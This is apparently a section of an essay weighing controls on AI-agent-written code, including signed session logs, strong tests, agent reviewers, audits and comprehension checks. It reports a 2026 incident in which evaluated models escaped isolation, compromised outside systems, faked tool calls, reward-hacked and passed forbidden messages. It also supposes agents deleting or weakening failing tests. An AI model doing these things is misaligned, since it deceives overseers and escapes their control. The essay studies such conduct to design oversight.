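Kainan and Hershman propose a signed record that would preserve much of what is now lost when a session ends. The harness would log the prompts, the model's replies, and every tool call with its result, including test runs. When someone commits the code, another program would calculate a digest of each log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log. It would then sign a statement linking those digests to the commit. The company could refuse to merge or release any change without a valid statement.

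The signature proves that a particular signer produced the statement and that nobody has altered it since. As Kainan and Hershman acknowledge, it doesn't prove that the statement is true or complete, and it can't stop someone from deleting the whole record. The format requires an owner but makes reviewers, tools and model names optional. A company that wants to know which model wrote its code, or who reviewed it, would have to make those entries mandatory.

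After the limiter failed, such a record could show what Ada asked for, which tests the agent ran and when Gil's account approved the change, but not that Gil had read the code or that the tests were the right ones. It is probably more useful for exposing carelessness than for proving that someone was careful. For example, if the agent deleted a failing test before its last run, an investigator could find that in minutes.

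The logs have to come from a source that the agent can't influence. Kainan and Hershman describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models under evaluation got around their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An independent review found faked tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it assessed, so an agent's own report that it ran tests is weak evidence that it did.

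Full logs also have drawbacks, since they may contain passwords or customer data and give managers a detailed record of how each developer works. Kainan and Hershman describe the design but report no results from using it, so it is not known whether it would help investigators find causes faster. Even so, the design is the most direct answer to the missing record of verification, because it would at least preserve the facts that somebody needs to check.

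### Strong tests in place of reading

In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, author of the programming book *Clean Code*, announced that he no longer read any of the code his agents wrote. He relied instead on what he called "extreme constraints", including several kinds of tests and quality measures. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) starts from Martin's setup to make the best case for giving up line-by-line reading. He notes that Martin has since partly retreated from it.

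Seemann's first reaction was to ask how anyone could know that unread code was correct, although programmers have always misread code and even careful reviews miss faults. For Seemann, software engineering consists of making falsifiable predictions about a program and checking them quickly, which a test does whether or not anyone has read the code. An agent-driven process would only have to be better than the human one. He sees no inherent barrier to that, but he doesn't claim that anyone has achieved it.

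The main objection is that someone must still judge the tests. Seemann himself writes that the most common mistake in test-driven development, where programmers write each test before the code, is leaving out a test. If the agent tests only that the limiter accepts 100 calls a minute and refuses the next one, every test could pass even though nobody had specified the higher limit that paying customers should get.

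More testing of the same kind would not help. One of Martin's constraints was mutation testing, in which a program makes small changes to the code and checks whether any test then fails. If the program changed the limit from 100 to 101 and all the tests still passed, the developer would know the tests were too weak. But mutation testing can't reveal a requirement missing from both the code and the tests. An agent that writes the code and the tests can also build the same misunderstanding into both.

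A person who judges the tests needs to know what the program is for and which failures would matter. Judging the tests may take less time than reading all the code, and it is probably a better way to find faults that a test can detect. It is a poor substitute for reading the code when the team needs to know why the code is structured as it is, for example before a major redesign.

Better tests don't settle who is responsible for the failures that remain. Seemann imagines a developer telling a judge that the language model wrote the bug, and the judge replying that the developer signed off on the release. He compares this to Denmark's approval of Tesla's self-driving system in June 2026, which was granted on the condition that the human driver remains responsible. A developer who approves releases without reading the code accepts a similar role, with the same risk of being blamed for something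 they barely controlled.

### Agents that review agents

The Linux kernel now has its own automated reviewer, Sashiko. According to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026), the project runs several leading models on each patch to filter out problems that one of them has made up. That should reduce false alarms, but it doesn't ensure that the models catch real faults.

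Having several reviewers helps most when they make different mistakes. If two agents each miss 20 per cent of faults independently, only 4 per cent will get past both, but if they always miss the same faults, the figure stays at 20 per cent. Models with similar training could easily be closer to the second case, especially if both see the author's explanation before they look at the code.

According to Kainan and Hershman, OpenAI reported that agents in the July incident had adopted goals from one another and engaged in reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended). The independent review found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages they were not supposed to share.

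This matters for review because a reviewing agent may also see what the coding agent did and which earlier changes were approved. An agent that has seen another agent weaken a test to make it pass might do the same or approve such a change. The incident is only indirect evidence for this, because the agents were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations, not reviewing code. But a company should not assume that its agents judge independently just because they run in separate sessions. It could give the reviewer only the task, the code and the test results, without other agents' conversations, although the reviewer would then lose some useful context.

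Newman and colleagues' study suggests that automated review alone doesn't solve the problem of volume. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and analysed 2,590 survey responses from July and August 2026. Developers who used AI for reviewing reported no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. The tools may still have helped, since the people with the most to review had the most reason to adopt them.

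Respondents found code review more useful when their organisation gave time and resources to it, or when authors checked more before asking for a review. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors go through rounds of AI review first, so that colleagues receive a cleaner change. This keeps a person in the process and moves some of the burden back to whoever commissioned the code. But reviewers will not necessarily learn more from a cleaner change. Half of the developers who answered the question said that review had become less valuable for learning new ways of coding, while 28 per cent disagreed.

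### Rotation, audits and comprehension checks

Three more controls target reviewers. The evidence for them is indirect, because none of the studies described here tested them on agent-written code.

A team could rotate its reviewers, so that Gil reads the limiter's folder this month and Chen reads it next month. More people would then know the code, and someone new might question a habit that Gil no longer notices. But programmers told Bacchelli and Bird that reviewers who know the files give deeper comments, so frequent rotation could make each review worse. The team could instead keep one regular reviewer and rotate a second, but this would take more reading in total.

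A company could also audit people who approve many changes in a row, though a long run does not prove carelessness. If 95 per cent of an agent's changes deserve approval, a perfect reviewer has about a 21 per cent chance of approving all of any given 30 consecutive changes. Over hundreds of reviews, nearly every careful reviewer would have such a run. The company should therefore check the code again rather than reprimand the reviewer.

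Auditing approved changes also has limits. If 2 per cent of them contain a serious fault, an auditor who rereads 50 and misses nothing has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. Finding none would still be consistent with a fault rate of almost 6 per cent. A small audit can therefore reveal very poor reviewing but can't show that reviewing is good. Planting known faults would measure reviewers' attention more directly, provided the company removes them before release.

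In a comprehension check, the commissioning developer or the reviewer would answer a few questions about the code before the merge. The kernel's maintainers can already ask such questions when they choose. In a study by Balepur and colleagues, people who used agents had more trouble explaining what their code was for than predicting what it would do. A good check would therefore require Ada to explain why the limiter works as it does, as well as predict what it will do with the next call.

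A short conversation would be more reliable than a form, because people could fill in a form with an agent's answers. The conversation takes time from two people, which would be wasteful for a corrected spelling mistake. It makes most sense for code that someone will have to repair under pressure. Of the controls described here, only this one directly tests whether the person who will be accountable for the code understands it.

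| Control | Status | Main cost | A study that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human signature and duty to understand | In force in Linux | Reading time for submitters and maintainers | Question a random sample of submitters before merging, then compare later faults |
| Ban on AI-written contributions | In force in Zig | Lost contributions; hard to enforce | Compare how many newcomers stay in similar projects with and without a ban |
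| Senior approval | Reported at Amazon, which disputes the account | Delays and pressure on a few people | Introduce the rule to teams in random order and compare outages |
| Risk-based approval | On sale from Cursor | Faults and code that nobody has read | Send a random tenth of low-risk changes to people anyway and compare faults |
| Signed process evidence | Published design | Storage, privacy and security | Give investigators past failures with and without the logs, and compare speed and accuracy |
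| Tests in place of reading | In use by some developers | Writing and judging the tests | Give one group time to read code and another the same time to improve tests, then count missed faults |
| Agents as reviewers | In use in Linux and at companies | Computing costs and shared mistakes | Plant faults and measure how often pairs of agents miss the same ones |
| Reviewer rotation | Untested proposal | Less familiar reviewers | Rotate reviewers in randomly chosen teams, then compare faults and knowledge of the code |
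| Audits of approval runs | Untested proposal | A second reading | Audit randomly chosen reviewers and see whether they catch more planted faults afterwards |
| Comprehension checks | Optional for maintainers in Linux | Time before each merge | Require checks for randomly chosen changes and compare how quickly people diagnose later failures |
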